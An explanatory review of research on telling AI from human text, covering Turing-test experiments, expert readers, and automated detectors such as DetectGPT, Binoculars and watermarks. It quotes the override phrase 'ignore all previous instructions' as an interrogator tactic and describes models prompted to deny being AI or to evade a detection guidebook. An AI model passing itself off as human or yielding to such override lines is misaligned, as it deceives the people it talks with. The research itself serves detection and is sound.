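Interrogators in a Turing test can ask almost anything, which should give them an advantage over people who only read. To measure that advantage, researchers had other people read the finished conversations and judge whether the same witnesses were human or AI. In the first such experiment, the readers did much worse than the interrogators, but in a better-controlled repeat they did nearly as well. Critics of the best-known Turing tests argue that the interrogators had too little time and incentive to try.

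### Judging someone else's conversation

In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), Rathi, Taylor and colleagues took 500 conversations from Jones and Bergen's public test, half with human witnesses and half with machines. 109 students at the University of California, San Diego, each read 50 of them.

The readers were right 48.6% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the interrogators who held the conversations. Most of this gap came from the GPT models, since the readers recognised humans and ELIZA about as well as the interrogators had. The readers judged GPT-4 with its best prompt to be human 78% of the time, while the interrogators had split almost evenly on it. They judged the real humans to be human only 58% of the time. On an equal mix of humans and this version of GPT-4, the readers would have been about 40% accurate, with a d′ of −0.57.

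Interrogators could follow up on a suspicious answer, but readers were limited to the questions already asked and couldn't see how long a witness took to reply. Either disadvantage might explain the 16-point gap, but so might the difference between the two groups. The interrogators had found the game on social media and chosen to play it, while the readers were students earning course credit who had 50 transcripts to get through.

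Readers also did worse on longer conversations, the opposite of what Rathi and colleagues had predicted. Interrogators could stop whenever they liked, and in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* only 30% of games lasted the full five minutes. Many of the short games may have ended early because the witness said something revealing, which a reader could also notice in the transcript. The result therefore probably doesn't mean that extra text misleads people.

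The students got slightly better over time, although nobody told them whether they were right. Many said they first looked for formal language and good grammar, and later became suspicious of misplaced slang and excessive informality. This change made sense because the best GPT-4 prompt included instructions to use slang and type in lowercase.

### A repeat with matched groups

In *Judging the Judges*, Rathi, Bergen and Jones recruited both groups from the same pool of students to remove the difference between them. The conversations came from the undergraduate experiment with GPT-4o, in which 111 students played 616 games. Fifty new students then read 50 transcripts each. The researchers ran half of the games, then half of the readings, then the rest of each, so that the groups took part at about the same time.

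| Experiment | Judges | Accuracy, all witnesses | Best machine witness called human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Interrogators | 65% | 51% |
| 2024 | Readers | 49% | 78% |
| Repeat | Interrogators | 64% | 77% |
| Repeat | Readers | 60% | 84% |

The interrogators' advantage shrank to four points and was no longer statistically significant. Even four points slightly overstates it, because machines were the witnesses in 64% of the games and readers did worse than interrogators only on machines. Readers correctly identified 53% of the machines and 73% of the humans, while interrogators identified 60% and 71%. With equal numbers of machines and humans, accuracy would have been 63% for readers and 65.5% for interrogators, or a d′ of 0.69 and 0.81. The real advantage could still be several points, but probably not 16.

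Rathi and colleagues suggest that readers did better in the repeat because they had more in common with the interrogators. A student reading another student's conversation might have asked similar questions, and knows how a fellow student would probably answer. Readers in the repeat agreed with the interrogator's verdict 68% of the time, up from 55% in the first experiment.

These readers still benefited from another person's questions, so the comparison measures only the part of questioning's value that comes from choosing the questions yourself. Someone reading an argument between strangers on a forum is worse off, since the strangers probably weren't testing each other.

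Choosing the questions helped surprisingly little. Perhaps the interrogators didn't know what to ask, or these models could handle anything a person was likely to ask in five minutes.

### What interrogators asked

The questions asked in Jones and Bergen's five-minute three-party games give some support to the idea that interrogators asked the wrong things. Interrogators made small talk about the witness's day, job or other personal details in 61% of games, and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. One game could fall into several categories. Interrogators asked directly whether the witness was human in 19% of games, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, although Turing's own sample questions included arithmetic.

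The most accurate interrogators used less common approaches. Some typed something strange, such as nonsense words or random keys, and others tried to break the model out of its role with a line such as "ignore all previous instructions". Asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least effective approaches.

This pattern may reflect how language models are trained. They learn from a great deal of writing about falling in love or feeling the wind on one's face, which they can draw on when asked about such experiences. Far less text shows how people react when a stranger types gibberish at them, so a model may respond as a helpful assistant would.

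An interrogator can also try to make a model break character. A model with a persona prompt stays in character by following written instructions, and because the interrogator's messages are also text, it may treat them as instructions too. A human witness just sees an odd remark. But a developer can train a model to ignore such attempts, so an interrogator can't rely on them for long.

Joseph Weintraub recommended gibberish in 1991, when Shieber asked how to detect Weintraub's prize-winning program. But the newer evidence for it is weak, because few interrogators tried these approaches and those who did may have been better at the game anyway. To find out whether the approaches work, researchers would have to assign them to interrogators at random.

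Interrogators most often explained their verdicts by citing the witness's style of writing (27%), but their most accurate verdicts rested on how the witness dealt with questions or on something the witness didn't know. Witnesses who didn't know something that "any AI should know" were usually people. Interrogators who knew more about language models, or who often used chatbots, were no more accurate than others.

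Personal experience was a more useful guide in the Finnish experiment, where games had no time limit. A question about someone's childhood may be more useful when the answer is a paragraph than when it is a few words.

### Were the tests too easy?

Rahimov and colleagues argue that a model can pass only because the usual tests make the interrogator's job too hard. They compared two designs with Mechanical Turk workers. In the simple test, participants had two minutes with one partner, for a flat 50 cents. In the enhanced test, they had five minutes with a human and a machine at once. If they identified the two correctly, they and the human each got another 50 cents, so the human had a reason to help. A short quiz screened out people who hadn't read the instructions.

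| Prompt | Right in the simple test | Right in the enhanced test |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 28 of 41 (68%) | 27 of 29 (93%) |
| Persona | 18 of 41 (44%) | 22 of 31 (71%) |

Both improvements are statistically significant, but the two columns measure different things. Every partner in the simple test was a machine, so its scores are hit rates, and 50% is the wrong baseline. Interrogators in Jones and Bergen's two-party tests took about a third of real humans for machines. If these workers were equally suspicious, they would have called a perfect imitation a machine about 33% of the time, so their 44% would show a little skill. On that assumption, the enhanced test still clearly improved detection of the model with a persona, raising d′ from about 0.3 to 0.8.

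The experiment can't show which change helped, because Rahimov and colleagues changed the time, pay, instructions and number of partners at once. It also provides little evidence about stronger models, because they used a version of Llama with one billion parameters, about a four-hundredth the size of the Llama model that Jones and Bergen tested. With its persona, the model won nine of 31 paired games, or 29%, not much better than ELIZA's 23% in Jones and Bergen's test.

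Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, followed Turing's 1950 paper as closely as they could. They set no time limit because, in their reading, Turing never specified one. At the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, each interrogator sat in a room with two laptops, one connected to a person and the other to GPT-4 Turbo. The interrogator gave a verdict by sticking a "HUMAN" note on one laptop and a "COMPUTER" note on the other. Because Turing wanted non-expert judges, the researchers excluded people from the computer science and philosophy departments.

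Interrogators correctly identified GPT-4 Turbo as the machine in 36 of 37 games, or 97%. The researchers also ran Turing's original game, in which a man pretends to be a woman, and interrogators were right in only 16 of 37 games. GPT-4 Turbo failed badly by Turing's standard, because it fooled interrogators far less often than the men did.

The lack of a time limit is an obvious explanation, and Rahimov and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that longer conversations help. Temtsin and colleagues found no significant link between a game's length and whether the interrogator was right, but that isn't strong evidence against the explanation. Interrogators chose when to stop, and they misjudged the machine only once, so there was almost no variation in accuracy for length to explain. The games with GPT-4 Turbo averaged 14 minutes, slightly less than the fixed 15 minutes in which Jones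 and Bergen's interrogators failed to identify GPT-5 or Llama reliably.

The prompt is a more likely cause. Temtsin and colleagues told the model to answer in formal language, in no more than two sentences, and to deny being a robot in a single sentence. They also told it to make frequent grammatical errors, which is odd in formal language. Jones and Bergen had the most success with prompts for casual typing and slang, and in their public test GPT-4 did far worse with other prompts. GPT-4 Turbo is also older than GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that their result may apply to other language models, but a test of one model with one unpromising prompt is weak evidence for that.

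Temtsin and colleagues have a better point about the 15-minute games, where interrogators' accuracy was closer to 50% than in the five-minute games. They ask whether still more time would have raised it, and it might have. Jones and Bergen themselves suggest trying tests of an hour or more, recruiting experts and paying people for correct answers.

Ricardo Restrepo Echavarría ran a smaller test over WhatsApp. Interrogators had about seven minutes and identified ChatGPT-4 in nine games out of ten. According to Temtsin and colleagues, he concluded that the model had a 0.98% probability of passing, but that number is the probability of getting exactly nine out of ten right by guessing. The result is good evidence that his interrogators could do better than chance. With only ten games, though, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy is wide, from about 60 to 98%.

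Human witnesses can also help more actively than they did in most of these tests. Michal Lewandowski and colleagues describe an online game that puts two people and a bot in a shared chat (in *ToM4AI 2025*, a workshop collection edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025). Each person tries to tell which of the other two is the bot, and the people win only if both are right. They won 76% of the games that ended in a win or a loss, whereas guessing would win 25%. If the two players' mistakes were independent, each was right about 87% of the time.

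Players gave up in about a quarter of all games, so the 76% may leave out some of the hardest ones. Games had no time limit and some lasted 25 minutes, but the share of human wins stopped rising after about three minutes. A few minutes may therefore be enough to identify a bot when people can work together and the bot has to keep up with a group conversation.

The critics have shown that interrogators can reliably catch some language models under good conditions. But Rahimov, Temtsin and Restrepo Echavarría all tested models weaker than GPT-4.5, so their results don't show whether GPT-4.5 with a good persona prompt would have failed under those conditions. Jones and Bergen didn't pay their interrogators for correct verdicts, so their results may understate what motivated people can do.

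### Does a score below 50% show a faulty experiment?

Rahimov and colleagues also argue that a machine should never "outperform" humans in a Turing test, so if interrogators are right less than half the time, the researchers must have run the experiment badly. They were objecting to the two-party test in which interrogators identified GPT-4 only 46% of the time. But human witnesses passed more often than GPT-4 in that test, so GPT-4 hadn't outperformed them.

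The objection makes more sense for a three-party test, where a machine indistinguishable from a typical person would win half its games. GPT-4.5 won 73%. Carelessness can't explain that, because careless answers push the score towards 50%. It could be explained if interrogators misunderstood the task and picked the machine on purpose, but then ELIZA should also have won most of its games, and it lost more than three quarters.

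Rahimov and colleagues also say that Jones and Bergen's interrogators got worse over successive rounds. Jones and Bergen report that accuracy varied significantly with the number of games played for Prolific workers, but not for undergraduates. GPT-4.5 won significantly more than half its games in both groups, so any decline among the Prolific workers can't explain the result in general.

Unmotivated human witnesses are a more serious possibility, since someone who gives dull one-word answers might well lose to a lively machine. That would limit GPT-4.5's win to these particular people and conditions, but it wouldn't make the interrogators' verdicts invalid.

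Interrogators can score below 50% even when both players are human. In Temtsin and colleagues' game between a man and a woman, interrogators were right 43% of the time. With 37 games, this could easily be chance, but the proposed rule would count it as a fault, along with the 44% in Rahimov and colleagues' own simple test.

### Listening to a conversation

People listening to recorded speech can't ask questions either, but they can judge the voice as well as the words. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, recorded 28 volunteers talking to nine speech-to-speech systems, including versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the conversations lasted 20 to 60 seconds. In an online game, 397 people listened to these recordings and to conversations between humans, and judged 2,968 times whether the second speaker was human.

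Listeners called the systems human between 7% and 31% of the time, compared with 87% for real people speaking English and 70% for those speaking Chinese. Even comparing the best system with the lower human figure gives a d′ of about 1, higher than in any of Jones and Bergen's two-party tests.

The researchers had made the task harder by removing recordings in which a system said it was an AI, evening out the pauses and volume, and leaving out many human conversations in which people interrupted each other. Enough cues remained for listeners to tell the systems from humans. When raters scored the recordings on 18 qualities, the systems came close to humans on logic and on remembering what had been said, but did much worse on rhythm, stress, emotion, and small imperfections such as "um" and audible breaths.

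Li and colleagues also had text-to-speech software perform written dialogues, some of them adapted from real human conversations. Listeners judged these performances human more often than they did most of the nine systems, but less often than real people. Both the systems' artificial voices and their way of holding a conversation therefore made them easier to identify.

Listeners' accuracy rose from 64.2% among those least familiar with AI to 78.8% among those most familiar, whereas familiarity made no difference in Jones and Bergen's text games. People who often use voice assistants may have learned how they sound, and a prompt can change a system's vocabulary more easily than the breathing sounds in its speech.

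Jones and Bergen chose their persona prompt after comparing several, but these systems had no equivalent preparation. The volunteers either opened with a personal remark or had the system play a role, such as a mother discussing exam grades or a friend back from a holiday. The results therefore describe lightly prompted voice products. Li and colleagues counted judgments only through mid-September 2025, so the results don't cover voice systems released since then.

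## Readers who can still tell, and the traces they use

In Jones and Bergen's chat games, people who often used chatbots were no better at identifying the machine than anyone else. Experience does seem to help with finished articles, at least for people who use language models for their own writing. These readers can usually point to the words or writing habits that made them suspicious.

### Five people who write with language models

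For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired freelancers to read 300 English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from American publications such as the New York Times and National Geographic. For each of these, a language model wrote a counterpart with the same title and subtitle and about the same length. The readers judged whether a person or AI wrote each article, rated their confidence and explained their decision in a paragraph, without being told which of their judgments were right.

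Russell and colleagues started with five readers and 60 articles, half of them by GPT-4o. Four of the readers either didn't use language models or never used them for writing. They caught 57% of the GPT-4o articles but also flagged about 52% of the human ones, so they were close to guessing. The fifth edited machine-written text every day and made almost no mistakes. The researchers then recruited four more people with a similar background, and all of them did well. Together, the five experienced readers caught 93% of the GPT-4o articles and flagged 3% of the human ones, which gives a d′ of about 3.3. Their confidence was 4.4 on a five-point scale, only slightly higher than the other four readers' 4.0.

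The five experienced readers then judged four more batches of 60 articles. One came from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and one from GPT-4o with an extra round of paraphrasing. The last two came from o1-Pro, which OpenAI released during the experiments. For the final batch, the researchers paid the readers to list the clues they looked for and combined the lists into a guidebook. They then gave o1-Pro the guidebook and told it to write articles that anyone following the guidebook would fail to detect.

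| Reader | GPT-4o caught | Claude caught | Paraphrased GPT-4o caught | o1-Pro caught | o1-Pro with guidebook caught | Human articles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 90% | 7% |
| 2 | 97% | 80% | 87% | 90% | 87% | 12% |
| 3 | 87% | 100% | 93% | 17% | 0% | 2% |
| 4 | 90% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| 5 | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 1% |
| Majority vote | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% | 0% |

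The majority vote was wrong about one of the 300 articles. Individual readers were right about 91% of the time on average. If their mistakes were independent, a majority vote of five such readers would be right about 99% of the time, and these readers did tend to look for different things. One noticed the names that models give to invented people, and another noticed how natural the quotations sounded.

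Reader 3 had caught 93% of the machine's articles in the first three batches, then missed 25 of o1-Pro's 30 articles and all 30 written with the guidebook. This reader took contractions, slang and words like "just" and "actually" as signs of a human writer, and o1-Pro used them often. Readers of Jakesch's profiles had made the same mistake with contractions. A reader who is good at detecting one model's writing may therefore miss the next model's, and Reader 3 could not have noticed the change without feedback.

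These results show that some people have the skill, but not how common it is, because the researchers looked for people who resembled someone who had already done well. The five also used the models for work such as editing and copywriting, so their professional experience with prose may explain part of their success.

### The traces they named

The experienced readers mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, more than any other kind of clue. They knew which words models overuse, such as "crucial", "vibrant" and "testament", while the readers without this experience suspected any fancy or unusual word. The experienced readers also knew that people make more grammatical mistakes than models do, while the others believed the opposite.

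Readers cited sentence structure in 36% of their explanations, mentioning phrases like "not only ... but also" and a habit of listing exactly three items. They also noticed that models switch to "notes" or "explains" where human journalists keep writing "says". About 22% of explanations cited quotations, because every expert quoted in an AI article seemed to speak in the same style as the article. Someone named Emily or Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's.

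The guidebook removed only some of these traces. Its instructions to o1-Pro included avoiding the overused words, and the names became more varied, but the articles still used titles such as "Dr." and "Prof." much more often than journalists do. The readers noticed the difference and chose the lowest confidence rating for 15% of the articles in that batch.

Some of the clues can also lead readers to mistake human writing for AI writing. When the experienced readers made this mistake about an article, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because a journalist had used a word like "delve". If people pick up such words from the AI text they read, this mistake could become more common.

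### Nineteen researchers and nine languages

*Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* found similar skill outside English. Its 19 readers were students and postdoctoral researchers who worked with language models, and each judged text in a native language. Over 16 datasets in nine languages, with almost 8,800 examples, their average accuracy was 87.6%. It varied a great deal, as these examples show:

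| Text | What readers saw | Readers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian news | A human and a machine text | 1 | 100% |
| English peer reviews | A human and a machine text | 1 | 99.8% |
| Chinese student essays | Two texts, each by either source | 3 | 97% |
| Japanese news | A human and a machine text | 2 | 86% |
| Russian academic summaries | One text | 1 | 80% |
| Kazakh Wikipedia | A human and a machine text | 2 | 80% |
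| Vietnamese Wikipedia | A human and a machine text | 1 | 51% |
| Arabic tweets | One text | 1 | 50% |

Most of these scores come from one or two people, so a low score may reflect the reader's ability as much as the difficulty of the text. The researchers think Wikipedia was hard because models were trained on so much of it, and tweets because they are short. The tweets were slightly easier to judge than the score suggests. The results for separate dialects imply that two thirds of the tweets were machine-written, and with an equal mix the reader would have been right about 53% of the time.

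The same reader will score higher on pairs of texts than on single texts, because comparing two is easier. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, a reader who is right about 80% of single texts should be right about 88% of pairs. The average of 87.6%, which comes mostly from pairs, therefore corresponds to about 79% on single texts. That is still far above chance, and the Russian reader got 80% on summaries with no second text to compare.

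The clues the readers reported overlap with those in English. Human texts contained more exact names, numbers, places and dates, and they varied more in length, structure and mood. Machine texts often lacked the regional, cultural and religious detail that a native speaker would expect. A reader could also get some of the pairs right from the layout alone, because the models produced bullet points and the symbols that mark bold text or headings, while the human texts were plain blocks. The human texts may have lost their formatting when they were collected.

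Readers did much worse in a larger experiment. Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, collected judgments from 214 people on 500 texts, half of them machine-written, in ten genres. About 59% of the 7,943 judgments that passed quality checks were right. That is clearly better than guessing (d′ of about 0.5), but not reliable enough to justify accusing a student of using AI. Structured and factual texts were the easiest to identify, and accuracy also depended on which model had written the text.

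### What the pooled results leave out

In reviews that combine many experiments, people perform at about chance. Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, pooled results from 56 papers on artificial text, images, audio and video. Their preprint, *As good as chance*, gives an average accuracy for text of 52.0% across 15 results, with a 95% confidence interval of 37 to 66%. That interval is wide enough to be compatible with either chance or a moderate ability to tell. The team last searched for papers in October 2024, before most of the models in the newer experiments existed.

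*Is it Cake or is it AI?* covers 30 studies from 2025 and 2026. In 17 of them, the researchers couldn't be confident that people did better than chance. Of the review's 24 accuracy estimates for text, only two were clearly above 50%.

That count makes people look worse than they were, because the review bases each confidence interval on the number of judges, however many texts each one read. Two people who rated application statements for a physical therapy programme were right 97% and 99% of the time, yet an interval based on two judges is so wide that it includes 50%. The same problem affects the 17 studies. In one, six judges were right 67% of the time, which was too few judges to rule out guessing, but the result doesn't show that they were guessing.

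An average can also hide a few excellent readers. If one person in twenty were right 95% of the time and everyone else guessed, average accuracy would be about 52%.

### Why the scores differ so much

Experience with machine text seems to matter more than knowledge of the subject. In one study in the review, 20 experienced oral surgeons read full research manuscripts of about 2,500 words from their own field and were right 54% of the time. Russell's readers did far better on much shorter articles about subjects they hadn't studied. Longer texts contain more evidence, but only readers who know what to look for can use it.

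Genre alone does not fully explain how accurately readers identify AI text. The Chinese readers were 97% accurate on student essays, but 60 trainee teachers in another of the reviewed studies scored 49.9%. The trainees had less experience with language models, and the AI essays they read were harder to identify because the models had written them to resemble the work of 17-year-olds. It is impossible to tell which of these two factors caused the lower score.

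The choice of model mainly affects readers who can spot AI text, since people who already miss the traces in a weak model's writing won't do noticeably worse with a strong one. Reader 3's accuracy fell from nearly perfect to very poor when the model changed. In *Can Humans Tell?*, ordinary participants rated news from small models with 7 billion parameters no differently from GPT-4o's. After about 30 texts, the same participants became less accurate and increasingly called everything fake, so fatigue can also lower scores.

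People are also better at spotting an AI when they know to look for one. Another study in the review had 21 women chat with a person or an AI. Those who knew beforehand that their partner might be an AI identified it with 85% accuracy, compared with 52% for those who didn't know.

### Learning from feedback

If detecting AI text depends on experience, people should be able to learn it. Brief training in 2021 had raised accuracy only to 55%, and feedback hadn't helped the people who judged freelancers' profiles. *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* reported a better result.

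The researchers gave GPT-4o the first 500 words of Czech texts from many genres and asked it to continue them in the same style. They then showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of passages, each about 100 words long. One passage in each pair came from GPT-4o's continuation and the other from the original. Some participants learned after every pair whether they had picked the human passage, while the rest saw their results only at the end. Nobody explained the answers or suggested what to look for.

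Participants who got feedback became significantly more accurate, and their confidence better matched their accuracy. Those without it made the most mistakes when they felt surest. Many participants started with wrong ideas about how rigid and readable machine text would be, and feedback helped correct them. The researchers had removed formatting marks from both passages, so participants must have learned something about the writing itself.

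Feedback may have worked here because each pair showed what a person and a machine had done with the same material. GPT-4o also wrote at a temperature of zero, always choosing the most likely next word, so a pattern readers noticed in one passage would probably reappear in the next. The freelancers' profiles offered neither advantage. In the experiment by Kalashnikova and colleagues, participants improved by only 0.1 to 0.2% with practice.

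The Czech participants learned to recognise text from one model given one prompt. The experiment doesn't show whether they would keep that skill if the model changed, as Reader 3 failed to do.

### Whether the trace is gone or readers miss it

Zhao and colleagues distinguished between these two possibilities by measuring the texts and the judges separately. They used the Strange Stories test, in which people read a short scene involving something like a lie or a misunderstanding and explain what a character was thinking or doing. The researchers paired human answers with answers by GPT-4 (119 pairs) or GPT-5 (120 pairs). They kept only answers that had earned full marks, so judges couldn't identify the human by looking for a mistake about the story.

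More than 3,800 people each judged a single pair, so nobody could improve with practice or get tired. Half had to pick the machine's answer and half the human's. GPT-4 and GPT-5 also judged pairs, each with its own generation's answers. The researchers also trained a simple classifier, a formula that compares the two answers on 12 features such as length, typos, punctuation and repetition.

| Judge | Measure | GPT-4's answers | GPT-5's answers |
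|---|---|---|---|
| People asked for the machine | d′ | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| People asked for the human | d′ | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| The model asked for the machine | d′ | 0.79 | 2.09 |
| The model asked for the human | d′ | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| Simple classifier | Accuracy | 98.3% | 92.5% |

For people, these values correspond to accuracies of roughly 77% and 72% with GPT-4's answers, and 66% and 55% with GPT-5's. GPT-5's own scores as a judge are better than they look, because Zhao and colleagues calculated d′ for each pair from only eight judgments and adjusted perfect scores downwards, which capped d′ at about 2.6. A score of 2 means that GPT-5 was right about 90% of the time.

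The trace weakened slightly between the two generations, and the classifier lost about six points. People lost more, about 11 points when they looked for the machine and 17 when they looked for the human. Most of the trace remained, since a formula with 12 inputs was right more than nine times out of ten on answers that people could barely tell apart.

The gap between the two tasks also suggests that people didn't use everything they noticed. Each pair contained one human and one machine answer, so finding either one also identified the other, and people who used everything they noticed would have done equally well at either task. But with GPT-5's answers, those asked to find the human answer did much worse than those asked to find the machine answer.

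One reason is that people were relying on an old cue. GPT-4's answers were longer than the human ones, and people correctly took length as a sign of the machine. GPT-5's answers were not longer, but people still gave weight to length and made little use of punctuation and typos, which were now the best cues for telling AI answers from human ones. Participants who used chatbots at least a few times a week had adjusted to the change and did better, but only when they were looking for the machine. The human answers and the participants also differed between the two experiments, so the new model may not account for the whole decline.

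GPT-4's score was negative because it tended to pick the longer answer, whether it was asked to find the machine's answer or the human's.

The judges also explained their choices, but their explanations didn't always match how they had chosen. When people tried to identify GPT-5's answer, the features they named overlapped with the ones that predicted their choices no more than randomly matched features would have. GPT-5 named many of the right features but sometimes got their direction wrong. For example, it said it took greater detail as a sign of AI, but its choices showed that it took detail as a sign of a person. The traces that Russell's readers listed therefore call for some caution too. Those readers could clearly tell the articles apart, but they may have been responding to more than they wrote down.

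Later models are even more accurate, and they need only one text rather than a pair. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues gave 72 models the same simple prompt and one document at a time. Accuracy at telling human prose from AI prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o to 75% for GPT-5.2, released in 2025, and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2, one of the latest models in the test. The newest models also still leave traces in their writing. When given stories, news articles and op-eds by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company 98% of the time.

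### Text written to pass as human

Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 and GPT-5 answer the question without asking them to imitate a person. The classifier picked up on the models' tidy spelling and dense punctuation. A prompt that asks for typos and looser punctuation might remove both cues, and GPT-4.5's persona prompt had already made it write casually. The 92.5% therefore applies to ordinary output, and the classifier might do much worse on text from someone trying to deceive it.

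Skilled readers are less accurate when models are prompted to imitate human writing more closely. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* had its readers write new prompts to correct the faults they had found, for instance by asking for concrete details or less uniform structure. The same readers then judged the new texts from 13 of the datasets, and their average accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 87.6% for the original texts. They still did much better than chance, partly because the models remained poor at cultural detail and at varying their structure. But these readers had written the prompts themselves, so they knew better than anyone what the models had been told to do.

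Further training can change a model's style more thoroughly than a prompt can. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025) compared literary passages from prompted models with passages from further-trained models. A commercial detector identified 97% of the prompted passages as AI-written, but only 3% of the others. Readers with graduate training in creative writing liked the prompted passages less when the detector rated them as more machine-like, partly because of the number of clichés. After the extra training, clichés no longer explained a significant part of the effect, so the training had changed the writing itself. A better judge might still have found traces of AI, but a reader who had learned to recognise AI text by its clichés would have had little evidence to use.

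## Automated detectors from 2019 to 2026

An AI-text detector estimates whether a language model wrote a text. The best detectors still performed well above chance after untrained readers no longer did, and by 2025 some commercial ones made very few mistakes on ordinary machine text. Many other detectors failed when a new model came out, and some flagged large numbers of human texts as machine-written.

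### Measuring how predictable a text is

Language models mostly write words that language models rate as probable. GLTR coloured these words for readers, but software can also combine the probabilities into a single score. The detector runs a text through a language model and records the probability the model gave each word, based on the words before it. From these probabilities it calculates the log loss, which is what training lowers and is called log-perplexity when used to score a text. A low score means the text is predictable, so the detector flags any text that scores below some threshold.

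Predictability alone is a weak test of whether a text is AI-written. A detector that used only a text's total probability was right 61 to 65% of the time when Ippolito and colleagues tried it on GPT-2 text. One difficulty is that predictability depends on the topic as well as the author. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking a chatbot for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Hardly any text mentions both capybaras and astrophysics, so a detector without access to the request rates the answer as unpredictable and classifies it as human.

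*DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compares each text with 100 slightly altered copies of itself. A second language model makes each copy by replacing random two-word stretches, up to 15% of the text, with its own words. The detector then calculates the log probability of the original and of each copy under the model suspected of writing the text, and subtracts the copies' average from the original's. If the suspected model did write the text, it chose words to which it assigned high probability, so most changes make the text less probable and the difference is large. A person doesn't choose words by the model's probabilities, so a change is about as likely to raise the probability as to lower it.

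On news articles generated by GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, DetectGPT raised the AUROC from 0.81 for the best earlier method of its type to 0.95. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a detector scores a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one, so guessing gives 0.5. DetectGPT is slow because it has to score a hundred copies of each text. It also works best with the probabilities of the model that generated the text, and OpenAI didn't make those available for ChatGPT.

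Binoculars, the detector that Hans and colleagues built, needs neither the copies nor the original model. It uses two similar language models and asks how unpredictable the text is compared with what a machine would have written at the same points:

B = Σᵢ log q(xᵢ) ÷ Σᵢ Σᵥ p(v) log q(v)

Here xᵢ is the token at position i, v runs through every token that could have appeared there, and p and q are the two models' probabilities at that position. The top line measures how unpredictable the real text is to the second model. The bottom line measures how unpredictable the text would be to the second model, on average, if the first model had chosen each token. Human text scores about 1, and Binoculars flags anything below 0.901.

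GPT-4's passage about the capybara had a log-perplexity of 2.20, well above the average for human text. But a machine's own choices at those points would also have been hard to predict, with an expected value of about 3.0. The ratio of the two was 0.73, low enough for Binoculars to flag the passage correctly. In tests on ChatGPT's news articles, stories and student essays, Binoculars caught more than 90% of the machine texts at a false positive rate of 0.01%. It tends to mistake famous texts, such as the US Constitution (which scored 0.76), for machine text, because they appear so often in training data that models can predict them almost word for word.

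### Trained classifiers and watermarks

To build a trained classifier, developers label texts as human or machine and train a model to predict the label, without specifying which features it should use. For each method of choosing words, Ippolito and colleagues trained classifiers on 250,000 human and 250,000 machine texts. The classifiers were 79 to 88% accurate, compared with 71% for the briefed students.

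These classifiers depended heavily on the text they were trained on. One trained on GPT-2's top-k text was right 90% of the time when tested with more top-k text, but only 44% of the time when GPT-2 could choose from its whole vocabulary.

Watermarking puts a hidden signal into the text as the model writes it. In one common scheme, a secret key and the previous token divide the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, and the program makes green tokens slightly more likely. The lists change with every token, so a reader notices nothing, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green at each step, 200 tokens of human text will contain about 100 green ones, give or take 7. The chance of human text containing 140 or more is less than one in ten million.

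Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text instead chooses each token through a tournament. The model draws a set of candidates according to its usual probabilities, and the key and the preceding tokens determine a series of random-looking scores for each candidate. Each round compares the remaining candidates in pairs and keeps the higher-scoring one from each pair, until one is left. To check a text, the detector recalculates the scores and tests whether their average is higher than expected by chance.

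A watermark can give much stronger evidence than a guess based on style, but only if the model's developer added one. Its absence doesn't show that a person wrote the text. Rewriting a text generally makes all these detectors less reliable, including those that look for watermarks.

### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

OpenAI released a trained classifier with GPT-2 in 2019 and reported that it was 95% accurate. Chen, Kang and colleagues (2023) tested it in *GPT-Sentinel*. It missed only 7% of GPT-2's text and wrongly flagged 6% of human texts, but it missed 87% of articles that ChatGPT had rephrased.

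Detectors trained on ChatGPT's articles also failed on GPT-2's text. The researchers trained two, which missed only 1% and 3% of ChatGPT's text but 97% and 90% of GPT-2's. This may be partly because ChatGPT was rewording human articles while GPT-2 was writing freely, so the detectors faced a different task as well as a different model.

OpenAI released another classifier in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT. By the company's figures, it caught 26% of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. That gives a d′ of 0.70 and an accuracy of 58.5% on an equal mix, which is better than untrained readers were doing but too inaccurate to justify accusing anyone. OpenAI withdrew it in July 2023 because of its low accuracy. Chen, Kang and colleagues had tested what appears to be the same classifier, and it missed 80% of ChatGPT's articles and flagged 5% of human ones.

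### False positives and non-native writers

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as AI-written. Eighteen of the TOEFL essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and all but two were flagged by at least one.

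People writing in a second language tend to use fewer words and simpler sentences, which makes their text more predictable. To test whether this was the cause, the researchers had ChatGPT give the TOEFL essays a more native-sounding vocabulary, and the share flagged fell to 12%. When ChatGPT simplified the wording of the American essays, the share rose to 57%. Both changes are good evidence that the detectors were responding to vocabulary. However, the samples were small, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2.

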